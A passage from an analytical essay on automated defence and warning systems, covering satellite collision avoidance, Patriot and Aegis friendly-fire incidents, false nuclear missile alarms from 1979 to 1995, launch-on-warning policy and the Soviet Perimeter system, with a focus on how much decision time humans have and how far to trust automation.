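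Such agreements become difficult when two large constellations both plan at short notice. Hejduk and colleagues first considered a central computer that would reject any new plan that conflicted with an existing one. They found that this would penalise operators who updated their plans often, because the latest to submit would always have to give way, while operators could avoid work by staying silent. A computer with a more sophisticated way of deciding who should give way would need private details about every satellite, and no country could force foreign operators to obey it.

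They settled on a shared list of dangerous encounters, in which each operator can claim the duty to move or refuse it. Once one operator claims it, the other should hold its course. If one refuses, the other knows it must move. Licensing authorities can check the record afterwards and discipline any operator that never takes its turn to move. An operator whose satellites can manoeuvre at short notice could still exploit the system by waiting until the other has to move.

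NASA tested the idea with Starling, a group of four small satellites. It had planned to fly them among Starlink's orbits but instead sent them 10 km higher, according to SpaceNews. The design called for checking each new plan in under a minute. To get enough encounters, the experimenters planned to lower the collision probability at which the satellites reacted. People would monitor the test, stop it if necessary, and handle any truly dangerous approach themselves. In the test, Starling accepted responsibility for moving, then planned and carried out a manoeuvre that resolved a close approach with a Starlink satellite. This shows that the scheme can work between two cooperative operators, but NASA's published account describes only this one success and gives no failure rate.

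### Debris does not deceive

An enemy could use the same list to claim responsibility for moving and then stay on course. It could also publish a false plan or change course after the last check. In a war, auditing the record months later would be too late to help.

Starlink's satellites mostly avoid objects that nobody is aiming at them. Debris does not follow a satellite that dodges, as a homing weapon would, and nobody steers it to exploit the threshold for dodging. The software also has more time to respond to debris. A missile attack like the Russian test of 2021 lasts about five and a half minutes, so it could begin and end between two of the ten-minute calculations that Hejduk and colleagues describe. Starlink's procedure was never meant to stop such an attack, and its record provides almost no evidence of whether it could.

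Part of that record is still useful to an attacker. SpaceX's filing lists the objects that caused the most manoeuvres. A Chinese satellite, Tiantie Keji, caused 1,809 in half a year, or about ten a day, and a Chinese government satellite, Yaogan-36 04C, caused 1,057. Nothing suggests that this was deliberate, and each manoeuvre uses only a little fuel. But these figures show an opponent who wanted to wear the constellation down that one satellite in the right orbit can make others move thousands of times a year. The 22 failures are also useful to an attacker, because the most common cause was poor data about the other object, which an enemy would try to create.

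The absence of a collision is also weaker evidence than it might seem after 207,152 manoeuvres. If every encounter had been right at the threshold, the expected number of collisions without any manoeuvres would have been 0.06. Many encounters were surely more dangerous, but the filing does not give the number.

### Evidence for trusting a satellite against an opponent

Starlink's collision avoidance is at Level 3 on Baker and Phillips's scale, the lowest level at which a satellite may manoeuvre to avoid a collision without human approval. The scale does not cover whether satellites should be allowed to do this.

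*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) rates autonomous systems on two separate nine-level scales. One rates the technology, from an idea to a system that has worked on the missions of several programmes. The other rates trust, based on who has found the system's behaviour acceptable and understandable. At the lowest levels this is only the designer, then a tester, then an operator. Level 8 requires an operator to have seen the system work in many conditions, including ones known to cause errors, and at Level 9 the whole community of operators accepts it. People who have high trust in an immature system are overconfident, while those who have low trust in a mature one leave a useful tool switched off.

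Engineers can list the conditions known to cause errors when avoiding debris, such as newly launched satellites and objects that radars track badly, but an opponent will look for conditions that are not on the list. To justify automatic dodging in wartime, a defender would therefore need tests in which a skilled team tries to fool the satellite with false plans, late manoeuvres and repeated harmless approaches. The testers should count missed attacks, wasted fuel and dangerous new paths as failures.

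Hobbs and colleagues describe two safe ways to run such tests. The software can choose actions without carrying them out, while operators compare its choices with their own. Two real satellites can also stay 50 km apart while their software treats them as 1 km apart, so that a mistake does not cause a collision.

If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate is below 3 ÷ n with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 3,000. Starlink has 3,000 encounters with debris and other satellites in three days, while a military satellite may never experience a real attack before a large-scale one. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the attack, and an opponent will try to make the attack different.

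Before letting a satellite shoot as well as avoid collisions, its operators would have to test separately how often it misidentifies a harmless satellite as a weapon.

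## Patriot and Aegis: air defences that can fire by themselves

Most of the evidence on automated weapons comes from air defence, especially the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists both among the weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves under defined conditions. Crews have used both systems in war, and have shot down missiles but also friendly and civilian aircraft.

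### How crew and machine divide the work

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and several launchers. Its computer tracks each object and classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot and similar Army systems for more than 35 years, describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so a human is on the loop. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

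Patriot crews use automatic mode against ballistic missiles because these engagements involve too many steps in too little time for people to take part in each one. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying Soviet warheads at the edge of space. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer ran most of the battle. That made sense in a nuclear war, when there would be little else in the sky to hit by mistake. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets, where a track is much easier to misjudge. Hawley calls the mode's logic brittle, meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous cases badly. Operators also had few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it.

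When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Crews did use it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and by Hawley's account the Army was far too confident in automatic mode afterwards, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft.

The worst Patriot failure of that war occurred when a Scud it did not stop hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, attributes the failure to a timing error that grew while the computer ran. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and stored each tenth about a ten-millionth of a second short. After 100 hours it had counted 3.6 million tenths and was wrong by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 m in that time, so the radar was searching in the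 wrong place. Specialists had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. An operator ready to cancel a mistaken shot could not have helped, because the system did not fire.

Aegis links a ship's radars, computers and missiles. Its computers classify targets and match each one with a weapon. The crew can approve every launch or choose more automatic settings, up to one called Auto-Special, in which the ship fires by itself at anything that meets conditions the captain has approved. These can include speed, height and direction, so a captain can allow automatic fire at a fast, low object from one side of the ship and have the crew decide on all other targets. This lets the captain authorise fire in advance more precisely than Patriot's all-or-nothing switch does. Many warships also carry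 Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar that can shoot at missiles in the last seconds before they hit.

### Three incidents in Iraq

Patriot did well against missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot protected over 30 days. Batteries engaged all nine, eight successfully and the ninth probably successfully. In the same period, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the region where about 60 Patriot units were operating.

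One of those aircraft was a British Tornado. A Patriot missile killed its pilot and navigator in the early hours of 23 March as they descended towards their base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and the descending jet met them. The battery also sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power without any warning in the cockpit.

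The crew had about one minute to decide, twice as long as the boost-phase studies allow. They fired in self-defence, as their rules permitted. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. Part of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of what was in the air and had almost nothing to check the computer's classification against.

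Two days later, according to Ding, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile that knocked out its radar. Nobody was hurt. Because a radar lock warns the pilot of a possible attack, the battery's mistake had forced the pilot to make a quick decision too.

By then commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which was supposed to give people a chance to check again before firing. On 2 April a track appeared that looked like a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the director only meant them to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The track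 was false, created by radar interference. The interceptor's seeker, which switches on near the target, instead picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and the plane's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, based on a US Central Command summary. In that account, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the plane itself for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. Neither account gives the crew's decision time in seconds. If Hawley is right, it was effectively zero, because the man who triggered the launch did not know he was doing so.

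Central Command's summary also says that the matching reports made everyone more confident. Two batteries with the same kind of radar and the same software are a poor check on each other, since both can make the same mistake. An operator in an orbital defence who compares two sensors would need sensors that go wrong in different ways.

Nobody aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board thought there had been enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley attributes the board's view to hindsight, and has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit. His account weakens the case for launching an orbital interceptor early and deciding in flight whether to hit the target. An abort command is useful only if someone finds a reason to doubt the original classification while there is still time to abort.

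Two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. (Ding counts three out of twelve because he includes the F-16.) Yet 99.995 per cent of the 41,000 sorties came to no harm from Patriot. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very small error rate produced two false targets alongside nine real ones.

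### Why the crews trusted the machine

The Defense Science Board identified three main weaknesses. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Different air-defence systems did not share their tracks properly, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would need such a design, but found that it did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft and recommended giving operators more control.

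Hawley also writes that when the machine does nearly everything, operators mostly watch, and people are bad at staying alert for something that almost never happens. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute, the crew have to work out what the system is doing and whether it is right, using skills they seldom use otherwise. They have also seen it be right so often that they have come to think checking is a waste of time.

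More automation therefore calls for more expertise, but after 1991 the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper. He writes that the official requirement for human control could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station", and concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

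There is good reason to believe him, since he made the prediction eleven years in advance. But the Tornado shootdown only partly supports him, because even an expert crew might have fired at a track that met the criteria, did not respond and seemed to be heading straight for them. Ding puts more of the blame on how the Army buys software, because soldiers could test Patriot only when it was too late to change the design. The Army fielded one early control panel even though, Hawley told Ding, it was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings.

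Restoring human control also weakened the defence. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and had to approve every shot. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for approval, so Patriot was practically unusable against them for the rest of the war, though no more came. Hawley still wants a high level of automation against mass attacks, because operators who supervise too closely would be overwhelmed. The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but he reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests whenever events did not follow the script.

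### Two ships whose crews decided

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun did not fire. The captain, Glenn Brindel, said he normally kept it in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, and that he had no time to switch it to automatic (*No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Los Angeles Times).

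The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* gives a timeline of the last minutes before the ship was hit. At 21:07 the weapons officer noticed that the jet had changed course. Someone called the captain but could not find him. At 21:08 the crew radioed the jet to ask who it was, just as its pilot was firing the second missile. A technician heard the jet's radar lock on to the ship, and at about the same time the crew put Phalanx on standby. At 21:09 a lookout reported an incoming missile, but nobody told the officer in charge of the response. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the ship's own fire-control radar locked on to the jet about five seconds before the first hit.

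The Stark's crew had roughly two minutes and several warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that a Navy investigation concluded the ship could have defended itself if the crew had used its weapons properly. Automatic mode might have saved the ship, but unnamed sources in the newspaper's *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that the Phalanx was not in full working order and should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode.

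Brindel had a good reason for keeping the gun in manual, because in automatic it could have fired on harmless aircraft. The loss of the Tornado sixteen years later showed that such mistakes can happen. But the ship had no rule for when to switch to automatic. Brindel could have ordered in advance that Phalanx be switched as soon as any aircraft locked its radar on to the ship, so that nobody would have had to find him first. This would still have endangered some harmless aircraft, but for a few minutes at a time instead of all day.

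A year later, on 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the plane appeared on radar. Aegis showed the plane climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, they also misread its speed and bearing, and the missiles destroyed the airliner when it was nine miles away.

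Ding traces part of the error to the display. It showed the plane's altitude but not whether the plane was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued in the 1970s for adding an indicator of altitude change. His managers objected that the screen had little room, that operators already had too much to read and that the radar might not measure the change well enough.

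The way Aegis numbers aircraft may also have misled the crew. When two ships track the same plane, Aegis can merge their records under one number and reuse the other. One later reconstruction suggests that it did this with the airliner and gave the old number to an American jet that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received correct data about the wrong plane, which was descending. Another explanation is that someone read out the shrinking distance as if it were the altitude. The original investigation put more weight on stress and on the crew interpreting what they saw to fit the attack they expected.

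The Vincennes crew had about four times as long to act as the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado, but a false report spread among them during that time. Asking a superior might not have helped. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US military officer, first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The plane was actually climbing and inside the corridor.

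A machine would not necessarily have done better. It would not have fired on flight 655 if its rule was to fire only at descending aircraft, but it would have destroyed the plane if its rule was to fire at any unidentified aircraft within ten miles. People make such a system safer when they know something the rule does not cover, such as an airline timetable, and can understand the machine's display.

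### Salvos and friendly fire since 2024

Recent attacks have been far larger than Iraq's nine missiles. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, which said that it and its allies had stopped 99 per cent of them. That October Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles, and dozens got through, many landing on an airbase. In June 2025 it fired more than 500 in twelve days, and Israeli officials said that 80 to 90 per cent were intercepted. Iran also fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, a US base in Qatar. President Trump said that the defenders had stopped 13 and let the other through because it was not a threat.

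These figures come from the defenders and do not show who or what approved each shot. They are therefore evidence of how well the radars, interceptors and crews worked together, not of how well automatic firing worked. Some of the work must still have been automatic, because a large salvo leaves operators only seconds for each missile.

The clearest friendly-fire case of the period resulted from a human decision. On 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser in the Red Sea, shot down an American F/A-18 and fired at another. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation found that the jets had been mistaken for anti-ship missiles, and that the ship's captain had a poor grasp of what was in the air around him and wrongly decided to fire. The error was similar to the one on the Vincennes 36 years earlier, despite the improvements made to Aegis since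 then.

There is much less evidence on a more recent case. *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire*, a post on the opinion blog flyingpenguin, compares the loss of three American jets to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The comparison does not establish that automation caused the recent losses, because a crew firing by hand can make the same mistake, as the Gettysburg's crew did.

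### Automatic alerts to the public

The earlier inequality for weighing mistakes allows Israel's automatic public alerts, which Gopalaswamy and Dant present as a model, to go out on very weak evidence. Suppose a false alert does one unit of harm, through lost work and minor injuries, and a justified one prevents 200. The alert should then go out when the chance of a real attack exceeds 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5 per cent, which is too low for any air force to let a battery shoot at aircraft.

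The alert also takes no time away from the decision to fire. The same track can set off the sirens at once while the crew use the remaining time to study it. False alerts still have to be fairly rare, because people who have repeatedly run to a shelter for nothing may start to ignore the sirens.

A satellite operator could use a suspicious track in the same way, to warn other operators automatically while a weapon waited for better evidence.

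### What carries over to orbit

Patriot's automatic logic began in a system designed for the edge of space, and it is probably better suited to stopping warheads coasting through space after a nuclear attack has begun than it was to the skies over Kuwait. It is less suited to boost-phase defence in peacetime, when nearly every rocket is harmless and a target is less likely to be hostile than it was for Patriot. Advance notice of a launch helps identify a rocket as peaceful, much as IFF identifies an aircraft as friendly, and it can fail in similar ways. If the notice for a peaceful rocket went missing, an automatic interceptor could mistake the rocket for a threat, as Patriot did with the Tornado whose transponder had failed.

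Designers would also have to decide how broadly to define a threat, the decision that went wrong in the Tornado's case. Broad criteria catch weapons nobody has seen before, but they also include more harmless objects. Patriot's programmers could have narrowed their criteria by using what was known about Iraq's weapons, whereas much less is known about what an attack in orbit would look like.

The biggest difference between these systems and orbital interceptors is practice. Patriot and Aegis crews had years of live tracks to learn from, including a month in which Patriot crews operated while friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Orbital interceptors have had no comparable use. Hawley advises building trust gradually and separately for each kind of situation, which nobody can do with a weapon that has never been used against a real target. Simulators help, but he warns that they are weakest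 at reproducing the extreme cases in which a person has to step in. Sea trials can also mislead. According to Ding, US auditors found before the Vincennes incident that Aegis crews could work out roughly where and when the test targets would appear.

Patriot's commanders also had time to change their procedure after their first mistake, shooting down the Tornado, though the new procedure contributed to White's death ten days later. A large attack in space could be over before anyone noticed that a rule was faulty, and every interceptor in the constellation might be following that rule. Operators could limit the damage by capping the number of interceptors a rule may release before a person has to renew it, but an attacker who learned the cap would send more missiles than that number of interceptors could stop.

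## False missile warnings and what the minutes were used for

Officers who watch for a nuclear attack usually have more time than a Patriot crew, but a mistake by them could contribute to the deaths of millions of people. On at least four occasions between 1979 and 1995, American or Russian officers had to judge a serious warning of an attack that was not happening:

| Date and country | Signal | Time to impact, if real | Who judged it | What cleared it |
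|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, US | Test data showed a mass raid | Minutes for submarine missiles, about 30 for ICBMs | Officers at several command posts | Satellites and radars were working and detected no missiles |
| 3 June 1980, US | A faulty chip produced random missile counts | The same | The same | Sensors detected nothing, and the displays disagreed |
| 26 September 1983, USSR | A satellite reported five ICBM launches | About 30 minutes | Stanislav Petrov and the officers above him | Five missiles seemed too few, and radars detected nothing |
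| 25 January 1995, Russia | Radar tracked a real rocket | About 10 to 15 minutes | Radar officers, the General Staff and President Yeltsin | The rocket's path led away from Russia |

### Test data on a live display

On 9 November 1979 the computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, displayed a mass missile raid with more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. Simulated attack data had entered the live warning system, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter in a memo reproduced in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computers, so they noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and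 showed no attack. An emergency conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes.

*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, shows that technicians were testing software that simulated an attack, and its output reached the live display in a way that NORAD could not later reproduce. Newspapers had wrongly reported that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown had a reason to reassure Carter, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had the military's reports.

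### A chip that turned zeros into twos

Seven months later, a fault in the messages NORAD sent out caused another false alert. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed the incident for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

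Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. Its officers phoned NORAD, which had detected nothing and had no screen showing the data it was sending out. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then reported ICBMs, and later the Pentagon's display reported submarine-launched missiles. Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no launches, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and their displays showed different attacks.

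The duty officer had standing orders to have crews start their engines on any sign of attack, as a protective measure. Authorising this in advance was reasonable because the crews could switch the engines off again. After the incident, the officer usually had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before ordering an engine start. Some crews started their engines again on 6 June, when NORAD recreated the fault to find its cause, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

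One of the best-known stories about these alarms may combine two of them. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told a colleague that a phone call had woken him at three in the morning with news of 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. He was a minute from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to June 1980. The hour fits June, and so does the figure of 2,200, which a faulty chip that wrote twos could have produced. But that fault could not have produced 250, and Brzezinski's colleague blamed an exercise tape, which fits November.

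Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) said that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both conclusions can be right. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to Carter of "tremendous danger". Soviet officers could not see NORAD's screens, but they might have detected American aircraft taking off and raised their own alert in response.

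Hart and Goldwater also noticed that the command posts seemed confused after deciding that the data were false. They asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that began with a burst of false data. An attacker able to tamper with the warning system would have good reason to try starting an attack this way.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Reflected sunlight may have caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that a Soviet warning satellite, the American missile fields in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line that night. High clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor, where it would have looked like rocket exhaust. This explanation is an inference from the geometry, but the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite with a different view the following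 year, which supports it.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that checked the satellites' warnings. The system reported one launch, then four more. Petrov judged the alarm false, mainly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the satellites, and ground radars that should have picked up the missiles minutes later showed nothing unusual. He had to make his first judgement before this radar evidence, the best available, arrived.

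His decision was brave and correct, but it is doubtful that he prevented a nuclear war by himself:

- He did not necessarily keep the alarm from his superiors. Forden and colleagues think that the computer may have passed it to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov recalled people there calling him for information. They write that he took no action, although he did report that he considered the alarm false.
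- He had no authority to launch anything. Several levels of command stood between him and the political leaders, and any of them might have recognised the error.
- Soviet forces had mainly prepared to retaliate after an attack had landed. A satellite alarm might have led the General Staff to send a preliminary command that readied the forces, but they would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching.

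The last point is the most disputed. A later collection, National Security Archive (2019), notes that Soviet nuclear strategy is largely undocumented. It also reports that Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied that strategy, believed launching on warning became central to it as the warning systems improved. If that was true by 1983, Petrov's judgement mattered more, but nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

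### A research rocket over the Norwegian Sea

The fourth warning was caused by a real rocket. On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Its climb looked on a Russian radar like that of an American submarine-launched missile, perhaps one meant to explode high above Russia and blind its radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

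The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. After several minutes of tracking, officers could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen. Russia has not published its full records, so it is hard to say how seriously anyone considered retaliation. Some specialists think later accounts exaggerate the danger. The failure of the launch notice is less uncertain, and the same kind of failure could lead an automatic interceptor to destroy a peaceful launch.

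### From detection to a president's order

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. "Launch under attack" often means the same thing, though some planners used it for a launch that waits for firmer confirmation. The published times come from different decades and describe different parts of the process:

| What the estimate covers | Minutes |
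|---|---|
| Flight of an ICBM from Russia to the United States | About 30 |
| Warning of an ICBM attack from satellites | 25 to 30 |
| Warning of an ICBM attack from the first ground radars | 15 |
| Warning of a missile from a submarine near the US coast | 3 to 7 |
| The president's time to order retaliation, as Brzezinski understood it | 3 to 7 |
| From the president's decision until US missiles are at high altitude | About 7 |

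If detection and tracking take one minute and communication takes another, a 30-minute attack leaves 30 − (1 + 1 + 7) = 21 minutes to assess the warning and decide. Officers used almost six of those minutes in November 1979. Reaching the president, connecting advisers and explaining the options would take more, so the estimates of the president's share are short. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes.

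By the same calculation, a missile with a ten-minute flight from a nearby submarine would leave only one minute. Such missiles could destroy Washington and the command posts while the ICBMs were still on their way. In October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile, Colonel William Odom of the White House staff got a call at four in the morning. He told Brzezinski that the experience made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

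### Whether to keep the option

Supporters of launch on warning want to deter an attack on missile silos by making the attacker unsure whether the missiles will still be there when the warheads arrive. Brown argued in 1970 that this would make such an attack risky and unattractive. Reagan later issued a directive that ruled out irrevocable reliance on launch on warning but sought to keep Soviet planners uncertain about it. This is probably the strongest version of the argument, because deterrence then requires only the ability to launch, and a president could still decide to wait.

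Odom wanted to cancel the option. He wrote in 1979 that warning systems were not good enough to show that American missiles were under attack, and that the planned strike would hit empty Soviet silos. Government analysts had objected earlier that a missile, unlike a bomber, can't be called back. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, called the policy "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis. As defense secretary, Robert McNamara reportedly said he would rather have 10,000 missiles, so that enough would survive an attack.

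The case for launching early is weaker for a country with submarines at sea, because they can retaliate days later even if the country loses some of its other missiles by waiting. The case is stronger for a country whose forces are few and easy to find, though its leaders also have the most to lose from a false alarm. A president can keep the option of launching early for deterrence and intend never to use it, but the crews must keep practising it and the missiles must stay ready. In a real alarm, advisers would then be presenting a familiar procedure to a president with a few minutes to reject it.

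### What an automatic system would have done

A system that retaliated whenever the main display showed a large attack would have started a nuclear war in November 1979 and might have started one in June 1980. A rule based on Petrov's reasoning, to ignore attacks by only a few missiles, would have prevented retaliation in 1983 and 1995, but not in 1979, when the simulated attack was as large as a real one. Checking the sensors directly would have exposed the American errors of 1979 and 1980, and a computer could have made that check faster than people did.

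Even two agreeing sensors may be too little evidence for retaliation. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possibly threatening detections between January 1979 and June 1980, or about 98 a year. If a real attack happens once in a thousand years, the chance that any one of these detections is real is about 1 in 100,000. Reaching the 99 per cent threshold used earlier for retaliation would require evidence about ten million times more likely in a real attack than in a false alarm. For a response with a threshold of 1 per cent, a factor of about a thousand would be enough. A crisis makes a real attack more likely, which lowers both factors, but it also makes a mistake more dangerous.

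Automatic interception would have done much less harm. In the two American cases, interceptors fired at the missiles on the display would have had nothing to hit. In 1983 a Soviet boost-phase defence might have fired at sunlit clouds over Montana. Ground radar could not have corrected the error in time, because it would have detected real missiles only about a quarter of an hour after launch, and such interceptors are useful for only roughly two minutes. A second satellite with a different view might have helped. The 1995 research rocket was a real object, so an automatic defence could have destroyed it.

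A mistaken interception can still do harm. If Soviet interceptors had fallen on Montana in 1983, they could have looked like the start of an attack, and destroying the Norwegian rocket would have been an attack on another country's property. In both cases, people would have had time to explain and apologise, unlike after a nuclear launch.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, expect good automation to process information faster and give leaders more time. They warn that operators may surrender their judgement to a machine. They also warn that rule-based systems perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee, which matters here because all four alarms had causes that somebody had failed to foresee.

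### How American officers handle doubtful warnings

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored US instruction on missile warning from 2011. The instruction may no longer be in force, but it shows how the military balanced speed against accuracy. For nuclear warning, it requires information to be "unambiguous", and the system checks for confirmation from both infrared sensors and radar. For shorter-range missiles aimed at troops in a region, it allows more false reports in return for faster warning, which is sensible when a warning sends soldiers to shelters.

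The two systems share satellites and ground stations, so one fault can affect both. Operators of the regional system normally have to take two actions to release a warning, which prevents accidental messages. In a crisis, a site commander may reduce this to one. That saves little time and removes a safeguard when a false message would do the most harm, although the message still has to pass further checks. According to the instruction, designers can adjust the rate of false reports but can never eliminate them. GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events at NORAD were continuing despite the improvements made after 1980.

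### Whether defences would give leaders more time

A defence that could reliably stop a few missiles would have made Petrov's alarm less frightening. If the five missiles had been real, Soviet leaders could have waited to see whether the defence stopped them. The same applies to an accidental launch or a small attack by North Korea.

Even a defence that stops only some of the warheads in a large attack could weaken the case for launching early. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 400 American missile silos, and each warhead that arrives has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. On average, 16 missiles survive. If a defence stops half the warheads, 144 survive. The attacker can reduce that to about 52 by aiming four warheads at each silo, but this takes twice as many warheads. It also leaves about three times as many missiles as the original two-warhead attack would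 leave with no defence.

A defence that makes one country's president calmer could also leave the opponent with less time to decide. A country that fears the missiles it has left after a first strike could not get through the defence has more reason to fire all its missiles at the first warning. Horowitz and colleagues expect the countries most worried about their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automation. Leaders also gain nothing from a defence that depends on warning satellites an attacker has already disabled.

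### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", in case an American attack killed its leaders before they could order retaliation. The National Security Archive's 2012 account, which relies on the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, describes a semi-automatic system in which a few officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets if certain conditions held, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. The rockets would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

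On this description, the leaders give an advance authorisation and the officers in the bunker are in the loop. But the officers might have little basis for judgement, because they would be cut off from their superiors and would know little beyond the system's sensor readings. Blair was uneasy that so few people had so much automation around them. Former Soviet officers have said that designers considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, but the technical records remain secret, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone could bypass the crew.

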